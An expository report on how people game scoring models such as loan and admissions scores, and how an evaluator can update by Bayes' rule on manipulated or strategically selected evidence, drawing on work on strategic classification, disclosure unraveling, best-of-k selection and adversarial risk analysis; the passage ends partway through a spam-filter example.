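# Gaming of Scoring Models and How to Update on Strategically Chosen Evidence

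## What gaming a score means and how Bayes' rule treats evidence

A scoring model is a formula or program that estimates a hidden trait of a person from things an outsider can observe. Lenders use one to estimate whether a borrower will repay, universities to estimate whether a student will do well, and insurers, employers and welfare agencies have their own. The people scored usually want a particular result, and many of them can change the model's inputs. They game the score when they change those inputs without changing the trait the model estimates. Economists study the problem as part of signaling and test design. Computer scientists call it "strategic classification" or "performative prediction", and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys their work.

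In a loan application, the lender is the *evaluator*, who sees the evidence and makes the decision. The borrower is the *applicant*, who wants approval whether or not the loan is a good idea. The applicant's *type* is whether they will repay, which the lender cannot see. To keep the arithmetic simple, a type here is either good (will repay) or bad (will not). The lender can see *features*, such as income, the age of the oldest account, or the savings on a bank statement. A *decision rule* maps features to a score or a decision. To build one, the lender counts how often past borrowers with a given feature repaid and assumes that new borrowers with the same feature will repay about as often, an assumption that gaming undermines.

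### What an applicant can do about a score

One feature might be a bank statement showing savings worth three monthly repayments. An applicant without such savings can edit the statement, or borrow the money from a brother for the week in which the bank issues the statement. Changing the feature in either way, without changing the applicant's type, is called *manipulation* or, in everyday language, gaming. Software has made the editing easy. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,018 people in which the papers respondents most often altered with AI were bank statements, employment documents and payslips. *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes fraudsters who go further and generate the whole applicant by machine to look perfect to an automated credit model.

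An applicant can also choose which documents to submit without altering any of them. Someone with two bank accounts can send the statement from the one without overdrafts and leave out the other. An applicant can also try several times and submit the best result, as students do when they retake the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. Both are *selection*, which means showing only some of the true evidence one holds. Everything in the file is accurate, so a check for forgeries will find nothing.

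An applicant who spends a year saving is an example of *improvement*, in which the feature changes because the type has changed. A household with three months of repayments in the bank really is less likely to miss one. Podimata uses cause and effect to separate features that change a person's true qualification when they change from features that merely accompany it. Opening more credit cards may raise a score without changing creditworthiness, while more hours of study make a better student. Many cases fall between the two (a test preparation course teaches some of the subject and some of the test), and Podimata lists telling them apart among the main challenges of the field.

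In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues reserve "gaming" for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. This report also uses the word for forgery, because a forged bank balance and one raised with money borrowed for a week affect the lender's inference in the same way, although the law treats them very differently.

The *best response* is the action that gives an applicant the greatest benefit after costs, given the decision rule. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, an applicant whom the rule would reject alters a feature exactly when the cost of doing so is smaller than the gain from acceptance. Costs differ between applicants because only some own the software or have the brother who is willing to help. *Gaming ability* describes how low a given applicant's cost of manipulation is.

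Evaluators knew about this problem long before machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once policymakers rely on it to steer the economy. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more loosely, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The *Lucas critique*, which the American economist Robert Lucas published a year later, gives a reason. People adjust their decisions to the policy they face, so a relation that held under the old policy is a poor guide to what will happen under a new one.

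Hardt and colleagues apply this to school admissions. The number of books in the parents' household predicts a child's success at school, so an admissions program could use it to select students. Once parents find out, they can buy books that nobody reads, and the number is no longer a good predictor.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that governs how a belief should change on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If 80 percent of applicants are good, the odds of good to bad are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Write E for the evidence. Then

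$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid E)}{P(\text{bad}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{good})}{P(E\mid\text{bad})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the lender's view before opening the file. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one type than under the other. Their product is the odds after the evidence, and converting these odds to a probability gives the *posterior*. Evidence raises the odds in the applicant's favor if the likelihood ratio is above 1, lowers them if it is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1, even when the evidence looks impressive.

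Gaming matters at the step where the lender chooses the likelihoods. The lender sees only a statement showing savings, not the savings themselves. The probability of seeing that statement depends on the applicant's type and on how applicants of that type behave, because a bad applicant may have the savings or may produce the statement without them. The likelihood is therefore P(E | type, behaviour). A lender who estimates it from old files assumes, usually without noticing, that applicants still behave as they did then.

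This is why the advice to "just use Bayes" works against some failures of measurement and not others. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated and nobody is cheating. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, with Bayes' rule as the remedy. That seems right, since the likelihoods don't change while the evaluator estimates them. In the adversarial kind, people game the measure, which changes the likelihoods. If a lender then applies Bayes' rule with last year's figures, the posterior will be correct for last year's applicants but may be wrong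 for this year's.

### One feature, with and without faking

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 800 of them good and 200 bad. The savings requirement is met by 90 percent of the good applicants (720 people) and 30 percent of the bad ones (60 people). As long as everybody is honest, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. Seeing that an applicant has the savings therefore raises the odds that the applicant is good from 4:1 to 12:1, and the probability from 0.80 to 0.92. The counts give the same answer, since 720 of the 780 applicants who show savings are good.

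That leaves 140 bad applicants without savings. If half of them forge a statement, 130 bad applicants show savings, or 65 percent of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.90 / 0.65, or about 1.38, and the posterior is 720 out of 850, or 0.85. If all 140 forge a statement, every bad applicant shows savings. The ratio is then 0.90 / 1.00, and the posterior is 720 out of 920, or 0.78, which is lower than the lender's prior of 0.80.

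| Bad applicants who fake (of 140) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "good" with the feature | Probability of "good" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 70 | 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 140 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The last row is correct, although it looks like a mistake. Eighty good applicants have no savings and, in this example, do not fake a statement. Once every bad applicant has a statement, those 80 are the only people without one, so an applicant who shows no savings is certain to repay. At 120 fakers, the proportion of good applicants is the same among people with and without statements, and the lender could ignore the statements without losing any information.

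The posterior falls below the prior only if some good applicants refrain from forging statements, and they may not. Podimata notes that most models in the field let every applicant respond strategically, including qualified ones whom the rule would reject. If the 80 also forge statements, all 1,000 files show savings, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the posterior returns to 0.80. The lender therefore needs to know the rate of faking in both groups to judge what a statement is worth as evidence.

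Faking also hurts people who had no part in it. The 720 good applicants with real savings behave the same way in both rows, but their score falls from 0.92 in the first to 0.85 in the second. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2018) describes the same trade-off from the manipulator's side, where falsification may bring better grades but devalues their meaning.

Selecting which results to show weakens evidence much as forgery does. In place of savings, the lender might use a test that good applicants pass 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent. If each applicant takes it three times, the attempts are independent, and the lender sees only the best result, a bad applicant shows a pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and a good one almost always does. The posterior after a pass is then 0.86 instead of 0.92, nearly the same loss as when half the bad applicants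 forged their statements.

### The circle between the rule and the likelihood

So far we have taken the number of fakers as given. In practice, applicants decide whether to fake, and the lender's rule determines what they gain by faking.

Suppose a good loan earns the lender $1,000 and a bad one loses it $9,000, so lending is profitable only when the probability of "good" is above 0.90. Approval is worth $2,000 to a bad applicant. The cost of a convincing forgery, including the risk of getting caught, is spread evenly across applicants from $0 to $4,000. In the honest data, an applicant with the feature has a 0.92 probability of being good, so the lender approves everyone who has it and expects a profit of $180,000 on 780 loans. But approval now depends on the statement, and half of the 140 bad applicants without savings forge one because it costs them less than approval is worth. The lender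 makes 850 loans, 130 of them bad, and loses $450,000.

The lender studies the new data, finds that the feature now indicates a probability of only 0.85, and stops treating it as grounds for approval. Applicants then gain nothing by forging a statement, so nobody does it. The next set of files is honest, the probability returns to 0.92, and a lender who trusts that figure starts approving again. The lender's rule determines the reward for faking, which determines how many people fake. The number of fakers determines the likelihood, which in turn determines the rule.

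Because of this loop, the lender can't settle on either approving or rejecting everyone with savings. It would have no reason to change its rule only if exactly 20 of the 140 forged, which puts the posterior at 0.90. It could get that result by approving about 29 percent of the people with savings, chosen at random. Such a rule is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is the best rule for the data it produces.

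*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes the general case. A naive evaluator estimates people's traits using data from before the rule existed, and the estimates go wrong once the rule is in force. A more sophisticated evaluator gathers new data and estimates again, but people then change their behaviour again, and this cycle may continue until it reaches a fixed point. The paper adds that the resulting rule may still match people's true traits poorly.

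In machine learning, the same loop is called retraining, which means repeatedly fitting the model to fresh data and deploying it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) report that practitioners often see retraining as a cat-and-mouse game, but they treat it as a process that may settle on a stable model. Their framework covers gaming as well as cases where the model changes the outcome itself. For example, a bank that predicts default and therefore charges a high interest rate can push the borrower into default. They prove that retraining settles when the data respond only weakly to the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved, and that it can fail to settle otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) states that when the data respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be intractably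 hard to compute.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In the simplest version of its model, the average outcome for people with given features is a stable part, which the model cannot influence, plus β times the model's current prediction. Each retraining multiplies the prediction's error, measured from the fixed point, by β. Gaming would make β negative, since a generous prediction for a feature attracts people who fake it. The error then changes sign every round. It halves each time if β is −0.5 but grows by half if β is −1.5, much like the lender who swings between approving and refusing. A penalty on large predictions divides the multiplier by 1 plus the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 1 turns −1.5 into −0.75 and the process settles.

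If β is the same for all features, the settled predictions are a scaled copy of the stable part and still rank people correctly. This is a strong assumption for gaming, because some features are far easier to fake than others. Hardt also analyzes the case where β varies across features, in which the predictions can be a distorted copy of the stable part.

An evaluator's best rule depends on how applicants behave, and their behaviour depends on the rule. Writers disagree about how to deal with this circularity. The evaluator can take behaviour as given, model the manipulation or selection, and apply Bayes' rule to the evidence it receives. With selected evidence this can lead to *unraveling*, a chain of inferences that ends with the evaluator treating silence as the worst news. The evaluator can also move first, as in the model of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, and choose a rule that allows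 for the applicants' best responses. Frankel and Kartik recommend *commitment*, in which the evaluator binds itself in advance to a rule that gives the data less weight than the posterior would justify, and keeps to it even when another reading later looks better. Others would choose a rule that makes real improvement the sensible way to raise a score. Many evaluators keep the rule secret, a defence that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues consider fragile because information about a rule leaks. Some of the disagreement is about how much information gaming destroys and whether evaluators, human or machine, correct for it when they should. The rest is about whether Bayes' rule gives a determinate answer when the likelihoods depend on behaviour that depends in turn on the answer.

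## Updating on evidence that someone chose to show

When applicants select their evidence but forge nothing, there is a strong case that Bayes' rule is all the lender needs, and that people go wrong by leaving the applicant's choice out of their description of the evidence. A lender who opens a clean bank statement learns that the account is clean and that the applicant chose to send this statement rather than something else or nothing. If the lender applies Bayes' rule to both facts together, the likelihoods already account for the applicant's choice, so the lender doesn't need to correct for it separately.

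### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues for this view with a story about two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. In *The Bottom Line*, a "clever arguer" writes at the foot of a page that the diamond is in box B, then fills the page with signs that favour B, such as its blue stamp, and leaves out all those that favour A. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks what a listener who cannot look at the boxes should do when the arguer may leave things out but may not lie. Boxes with a blue stamp are more likely to hold diamonds, so it seems that every true statement of this kind should move the listener towards B. But then an arguer with enough signs to pick from could make the listener believe anything.

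Yudkowsky answers that hearing a statement is different from observing the fact it reports. Given how the speaker chooses what to say, the listener should ask how likely the speaker would be to say this if the diamond is in B, and how likely if it is not.

Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky notes that the right posterior could be almost anything. It depends on how the person chose what to report, and we can easily calculate it for three ways of choosing.

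| How the speaker chooses | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picks flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and reports whatever they show | 8 | 0.89 |
| Picks three heads at random, if there are at least three | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1/16 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. The middle row is closest to the clever arguer, whose evidence gets weaker as the number of flips to choose from grows. With 100 flips, either coin is practically certain to give at least three heads, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1 and three true reports of heads leave the listener's probability at 0.50.

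The same reasoning applies when an applicant stops providing evidence. Suppose loan applicants may send favourable letters from past landlords. Good applicants have one, two or three such letters with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while for bad applicants the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Everyone sends all the letters they have, and the lender, who starts with a 0.80 probability that the applicant is good, reads them one by one. The first letter doesn't change this probability, because everyone has one. A second letter raises it to 0.86. If there are no more letters, it returns to 0.80, because good and bad applicants are equally likely to have exactly two. A third letter raises it to 0.91 instead. If the applicant sends only one letter, the probability falls to 0.62.

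Yudkowsky describes this pattern in a comment under his essay. The listener's belief rises while the arguer keeps making points and drops when the arguer says "therefore", because no more points will follow. Another commenter, "g", adds that belief should end where it began if the case is exactly as good as a competent arguer could make from evenly balanced facts. If lightning strikes the arguer just as the speech begins, the listener has learned almost nothing and should stay at about one half. A lender should likewise distinguish an applicant who stopped after two letters from one whose upload failed after two, for whom the right figure is still 0.86.

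None of this justifies a lender in ignoring everything an interested party sends. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an all-purpose excuse for dismissing unwelcome evidence. People who dislike a conclusion usually already know the best arguments against it, so they have no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding others. He is also fairly optimistic about hearing a clever arguer on each side, as courts do, at least when there are only two possible answers. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosing checkable information is costly, one party's disclosure can substitute for another's, and adding a party can leave the listener worse off.

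### When the lender can take evidence at face value

Modelling the speaker takes work and sometimes makes no difference. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, ask when one can skip it. They distinguish a "naive space", which contains only the ways the world might be, from a "sophisticated space", which pairs each of these with what the observer might be told. Someone who takes evidence at face value works in the naive space, eliminating the possibilities that the message rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

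This gives the right answer when a condition called *coarsening at random* holds. Write U for the set of possibilities that a message leaves open. The condition is that

$$P(\text{told } U\mid w)=P(\text{told } U\mid w')\quad\text{for all possible } w,w' \text{ in } U$$

In words, the observer was equally likely to get this message in every situation the message allows. The likelihood ratio between any two of those situations is then 1, so the message only rules out the other situations and leaves the relative odds of the remaining ones unchanged.

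The Monty Hall puzzle shows what happens when the condition fails. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and there are goats behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with a goat behind it, and this time opens door 3. At face value, doors 1 and 2 now have a probability of one half each. But if the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, while if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the player's first choice is right. The odds of door 1 against door 2 are then q to 1, so

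$$P(\text{car behind door 1}\mid\text{host opens door 3})=\frac{q}{1+q}$$

A host with no preference has q = 1/2, which gives 1/3, so the player should switch. A host who opens door 3 whenever he can has q = 1, which gives 1/2, the same as at face value. But this host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so when he does, the player's first choice is certainly wrong and the face-value answer of 1/2 is far too high. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that if there are two possible messages, and some but not all situations are compatible with both, the condition cannot hold for both messages, whatever the speaker's habits.

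The formula also depends on the host always revealing a goat. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* mentions two other hosts who could show the player the same open door and the same goat. If the host opens the same door regardless of what is behind it, the probability that the player has picked the right door is one half. If the host opens a door only when the player has picked the right one, the player should stay put.

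Suppose a loan applicant has two bank accounts, A and B, and each is clean (free of overdrafts) with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Applicants with one clean account send the lender that statement, and those with two pick one at random. If the lender receives a clean statement from account A, the probability that B is also clean is 1/3, because applicants with two clean accounts send A only half the time, while those with only A clean always send it. If the lender had chosen account A and found it clean, the probability would be 1/2.

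Having the lender choose is an example of a procedure that Grünwald and Halpern describe, in which something unconnected with the facts decides which question to ask and the observer gets the true answer. Coarsening at random holds under this procedure. It also holds, regardless of how people behave, if no two possible messages overlap, as when every applicant must send both statements. Conditions of this kind are common in medical statistics, where data may be missing because a sensor failed, but they are much less plausible when an applicant decides what goes missing.

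The lender cannot tell from the messages alone whether they are coarsened at random. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of messages is consistent with coarsening at random. They add that this consistency can require absurd assumptions. A lender who read the clean statements at face value would have to assume that nobody has two clean accounts, or that everybody with one clean account has two.

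### Why silence becomes bad news

Applicants can also send nothing. In 1981 two economists independently published an argument, now called unraveling, that this will not help them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may not lie, but does not have to give the number. If the seller labels a box "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty.

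Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and who can either show an employer their grades or keep quiet. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more show them. The silent students then average 2.9, so the employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who is silent. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 discloses too, and the average of the rest drops to about 2.23. This continues down to 2.0, because the best student in any silent group is above the group's average and gains by disclosing. In the end everyone discloses, except perhaps those at the bottom, who do equally well either way.

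In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters. This is the most favourable result for the view that Bayes' rule suffices, because the buyer loses nothing even though the salesman is completely free to choose which data to show.

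This result rests on strong assumptions. The evidence must be checkable and free to show, and the evaluator must know that the applicant has it. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If showing evidence costs something, the chain of disclosure stops before it reaches the lowest types. If types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the disclosure cost on the same scale is c, the condition in Smith's lecture implies that everyone below 2c stays silent, provided that c is less than one half.

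Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why company managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would move the share price but would not harm the business. Cost is a poor explanation in this case. Dye argues that managers can withhold forecasts because some managers have none and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

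The same thing can happen at a lender. Let an applicant's type be their own probability of repaying, spread evenly from 0 to 1. A share p of applicants have no evidence about it, and everyone else has a document that shows it exactly. Applicants with a document show it if their type is above some threshold T. Two groups are then silent. Those without a document make up a share p of all applicants and have an average type of 1/2. Those who are hiding one make up a share (1 − p)T and have an average type of T/2. An applicant exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between showing the document and being taken for an average silent applicant, so

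$$T=\frac{p\cdot\tfrac12+(1-p)T\cdot\tfrac{T}{2}}{p+(1-p)T}$$

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is

$$T=\frac{\sqrt p}{1+\sqrt p}$$

The threshold is 0.41 if half of all applicants hold evidence, 0.24 if 90 percent do, and still 0.09 if 99 percent do, so unraveling is complete only as that share approaches 100 percent. The threshold is also the lender's estimate for anyone who stays silent. Smith cites a result that no pattern of disclosure can make the average silent type lower than this, so a more sceptical estimate would not be justified.

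This is hard on applicants who have nothing to show, such as people who have never borrowed. Their true average is 0.50, but the lender estimates 0.41 in the first case and 0.24 in the second because it cannot tell them from people who are hiding something. The estimate falls as having evidence becomes more common. It is still correct in Bayesian terms, since it matches the average for all silent applicants.

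The model does not fully describe how people behave. Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news, more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. Economists have also used experiments to study whether the people receiving information are as suspicious of silence as the theory requires.

### The best of several tries

Sometimes the evaluator has time for only part of the evidence. Milgrom also finds an equilibrium for this case, in which the salesman shows the most favourable observations and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better. Retaking a test and submitting the best result is a simple example.

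Suppose a good applicant has an 80 percent chance of passing a test on each attempt, and a bad one has a 40 percent chance. A pass on a single attempt has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.40 = 2. If everyone submits the best of k independent attempts, a good applicant shows a pass with probability 1 − 0.2ᵏ and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.6ᵏ.

| Attempts (k) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | "Good" after a pass (prior 0.80) | "Good" after a fail |
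|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.80 | below 0.001 |

By the tenth attempt, a pass is nearly worthless as evidence. A record of ten fails is very strong evidence, but only about one applicant in 800 has one.

The last column suggests that selection doesn't always destroy information. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 of them good, and earns $1,000 on each good loan and loses $1,500 on each bad one. It makes $520,000 if it lends to everyone who passes a single test, and about $558,000 if it lends to everyone whose best of three is a pass, because it then turns away hardly any good applicants. If each bad loan costs $3,000 instead, the single test is better, with a profit of $400,000 compared with about $323,000.

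*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018; published in *Econometrica* in 2021) works out when selection helps for scores that vary continuously. In its basic model, a score is the applicant's type plus random noise. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise on one attempt is at most x. The best of k attempts has noise of at most x only if all k do, so selection changes the noise distribution from F to Fᵏ, which the evaluator knows and adjusts for.

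They compare one result that the applicant selected from k with one result taken at random. Selection raises everyone's score, but this does no harm in itself because the evaluator can raise the passing mark. Accuracy depends on whether the noise in the best score is more or less spread out than the noise in an ordinary one. They prove that a larger k makes the selected score more accurate, for every evaluator with a decision of this kind, if and only if −log F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. If that logarithm never curves downwards, a larger k makes the score less accurate. The theorem does not cover the test in the table, because it assumes that the noise has a log-concave density, and pass/fail results do not have one.

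The normal distribution and the similar logistic distribution meet the condition for selection to help. The exponential distribution, in which very large values are more common, meets the condition for selection to hurt. The Gumbel distribution is on the borderline, because taking the best of k adds exactly log k to the noise and leaves its spread unchanged. Roughly, selection helps when the noise has an upper tail no thicker than Gumbel's and a lower tail no thinner than Gumbel's.

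The effect can be large. Suppose that good applicants score two points higher than bad ones on average and that the noise has a standard deviation of one point. The lender sets the passing mark so that 10 percent of bad applicants pass. With normal noise and one attempt, 24 percent of good applicants fail. If the lender sees the best of three attempts and raises the mark so that 10 percent of bad applicants still pass, only 8 percent of good applicants fail. With exponential noise, the same change increases the failure rate among good applicants from 26 percent to 41 percent. Normal noise rarely raises a score by a very large amount, so the best of three is moderately inflated for nearly everyone and the lender can allow for it. Exponential noise produces very large increases more often, and three attempts give each applicant more chances to get one, which the lender can mistake for ability.

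For some noise distributions, whether selection helps depends on the evaluator. In slides on the same work, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) show that with uniform noise, selection helps an evaluator who needs a lot of convincing and hurts one who is inclined to accept. With Laplace noise, which has thicker tails, these effects are reversed.

These results compare the best score with a single random score, not with the whole record. A lender who saw all three scores could do at least as well as one who saw only the best. Other forms of selection can do more harm. For example, people who see only the results above a fixed cutoff lose accuracy even with normal noise. Applicants may not gain from retaking the test either. With Gumbel noise, an evaluator who expects k attempts accepts exactly as many people as before, so the applicants gain nothing from the extra tests they paid for,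 which Di Tillio and colleagues call a rat race.

### What the evaluator has to know

All these calculations assume that the lender knows how many times people take the test, how many applicants have no documents, and which account someone with two clean ones would send. Critics can fairly object that a real lender knows none of this. Grünwald and Halpern similarly point out that the probabilities in the sophisticated space are often unclear, and sometimes even its contents are. The space can also be too large to handle, since even a record of which of 100 people have a disease has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. The AI researcher Abram Demski has also argued that reasoning about a speaker's choices is very hard. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that what we really want to know is which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply.

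It matters a great deal whether the lender knows how many attempts an applicant needed to pass. Suppose 80 percent of good applicants and 40 percent of bad ones pass the test, and the lender sees only that an applicant passed.

| Who retakes the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| Half of each type, three attempts each | 1.51 | 0.86 |
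| Only bad applicants, three attempts each | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Only bad applicants, ten attempts each | 0.80 | 0.76 |

In the last row, a pass lowers the odds that an applicant is good, because most bad applicants pass eventually and a fifth of the good ones failed their only attempt. To know which row applies, the lender needs to know how often each type retakes the test, just as it needed the rate of faking in both groups to judge a forged statement.

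One Bayesian reply is that uncertainty about k is ordinary uncertainty. The lender can assign probabilities to the possible numbers of attempts and average the likelihoods, as in the second row. Not knowing k makes its estimates less accurate, but the method still works. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, and always does with Gumbel noise. But with normal noise and an even chance that k is 1 or 2, the evaluator often still does better than with a random score. However, a higher score may no longer be stronger evidence of ability. A very high score may suggest many attempts more strongly than it suggests ability, and applicants who realise this will stop sending their best score.

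Ignoring selection does not always harm the evaluator, either. Di Tillio and colleagues consider an evaluator who wrongly believes that each score is a first attempt. If the noise is symmetric and the evaluator starts out indifferent between accepting and rejecting, its expected payoff does not change when the number of attempts rises from one to two, because the loss from extra wrong acceptances equals the gain from avoiding wrong rejections. With normal noise, an evaluator who leans towards rejection can gain from the second attempt.

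The lender can also avoid the question by not letting the applicant choose what to show. It can name the account whose statement it wants, or ask for every attempt. This works only if the lender can check that the record is complete, and it may discourage people from producing evidence at all. In one example in *Strategic Sample Selection*, a researcher refuses to run a study unless selective reporting is allowed, and the evaluator is better off allowing it.

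The most practical reply is that a lender with repayment records does not need to know k. Suppose everyone takes the test three times and the lender has never heard of retakes. It will still find that about 83 percent of its borrowers who sent in a pass repaid, which is the correct posterior from the earlier table. Those borrowers also chose what to send, so the repayment rate already reflects their selection. This seems to me the best argument for the view, but it holds only while new applicants choose what to send in the same way as past applicants did. If the lender starts to reward a pass more generously, more people will retake the test and the 83 percent will be out of date.

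A lender with a new product has no such records, and may be unable to put even rough probabilities on how its applicants choose what to send. It then has no likelihoods for the formula. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes separate update rules for cases where the selection process is unknown.

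## Updating on altered evidence with a model of the manipulator

A lender with no record of how its applicants behave can still work out what they would gain by cheating. Working this out matters most when the evidence may be false, because even a complete file can then mislead the lender.

The lender must first condition on the right event. Write X for an applicant's features before anyone tampers with them and X′ for the features that reach the lender. An evaluator who ignores manipulation computes the probability of fraud given X = x′, which past data make easy to estimate. As *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) points out, the evaluator should use the probability given X′ = x′. For that it needs the likelihood of seeing x′ from a fraudster, which is a sum over every original that could lie behind it:

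$$P(X'=x'\mid\text{fraud})=\sum_x P(x\mid\text{fraud})\,P(x\to x'\mid\text{fraud})$$

The first factor is how common the original x is among fraudsters, and the second is the probability that a fraudster who starts with x changes it to x′. In the savings example, 30 percent of bad applicants have the savings and leave the statement alone. The other 70 percent have no savings, and half of them forge a statement. The sum is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, as before. If honest applicants also alter their features, the evaluator needs a second sum of the same form for them.

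The first factor comes from old, clean data. Most of the work in this field goes into estimating the second factor, which depends on what the manipulator wants, can do and expects.

### Forecasting what a manipulator will do

Research on this problem usually starts from *Adversarial Classification* (2004) by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, who treated classification as a game. The full game was too hard to solve, so they simplified it to three steps. The classifier finds the best rule for untampered data, the adversary finds the best attack on that rule, and the classifier then finds the best rule against that attack. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Adversarial classification*, object that this approach assumes each side knows all the other's costs and payoffs. A lender, for example, rarely knows what a forger pays for software. Dalvi's group had already called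 this assumption very strong.

*Adversarial risk analysis* does not make this assumption. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The evaluator assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible aims, resources and beliefs, draws values from them many times, and solves the opponent's decision problem for each draw. The evaluator's probability that the opponent will take an action is the share of draws in which that action is best for the opponent.

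Suppose that, in the lender example, the cost of forging is spread evenly across applicants from $0 to $4,000, approval is worth $2,000 to them, and the lender doesn't know how confident forgers are. It thinks they are equally likely to expect a forged statement to work every time or half the time. If they expect it to work every time, they forge when it costs less than $2,000, which is true of 50 percent of them. If they expect it to work half the time, they forge when it costs less than $1,000, which is true of 25 percent. The lender's forecast is the average, 37.5 percent, and its posterior for an applicant who shows savings is 0.86.

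Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty in forecasting what an opponent will do and what will result. *Aleatory* uncertainty concerns chance events once everyone has acted, such as whether a particular clerk spots a forgery. *Epistemic* uncertainty concerns the opponent's costs, gains and beliefs. *Concept* uncertainty concerns how the opponent decides, since some forgers calculate and others copy a friend. The evaluator can assign a probability to each way of deciding and average the forecasts using those probabilities as weights.

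Game theorists handle an unknown opponent differently. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) assume that the attacker is one of several types and that both sides know how probable each type is. In equilibrium the defender randomises the threshold above which it flags a case, because attackers could stay just below a fixed one. Although the two approaches make different assumptions, Banks and colleagues show that they lead to the same decision when the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move, but can differ when both move at once.

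### A spam filter that models the spammer

Naveiro and colleagues tested adversarial risk analysis on email. They represented each message by which of 54 words it contains, and a spammer could add one word to make a message look innocent. Their filter works in four steps.

1. An ordinary naive Bayes classifier, which treats words as independent once the type of message is given, learns from clean emails how common each kind of message is among spam and legitimate mail.
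2. When a message arrives, the filter lists its possible originals, which are the message itself and every version with one of its words removed. A message with ten of the 54 words has eleven possible originals.
3. For each original, the filter simulates the spammer's choice 1,000 times. Each round draws the spammer's gain, the cost of adding a word, the appetite for risk and the spammer's guess at the chance of being caught, and then finds the most attractive change. If 300 rounds end in the message received, the probability of that change is 0.30.
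4. The filter puts these probabilities into the sum above, applies Bayes' rule and picks the label with the higher expected payoff.

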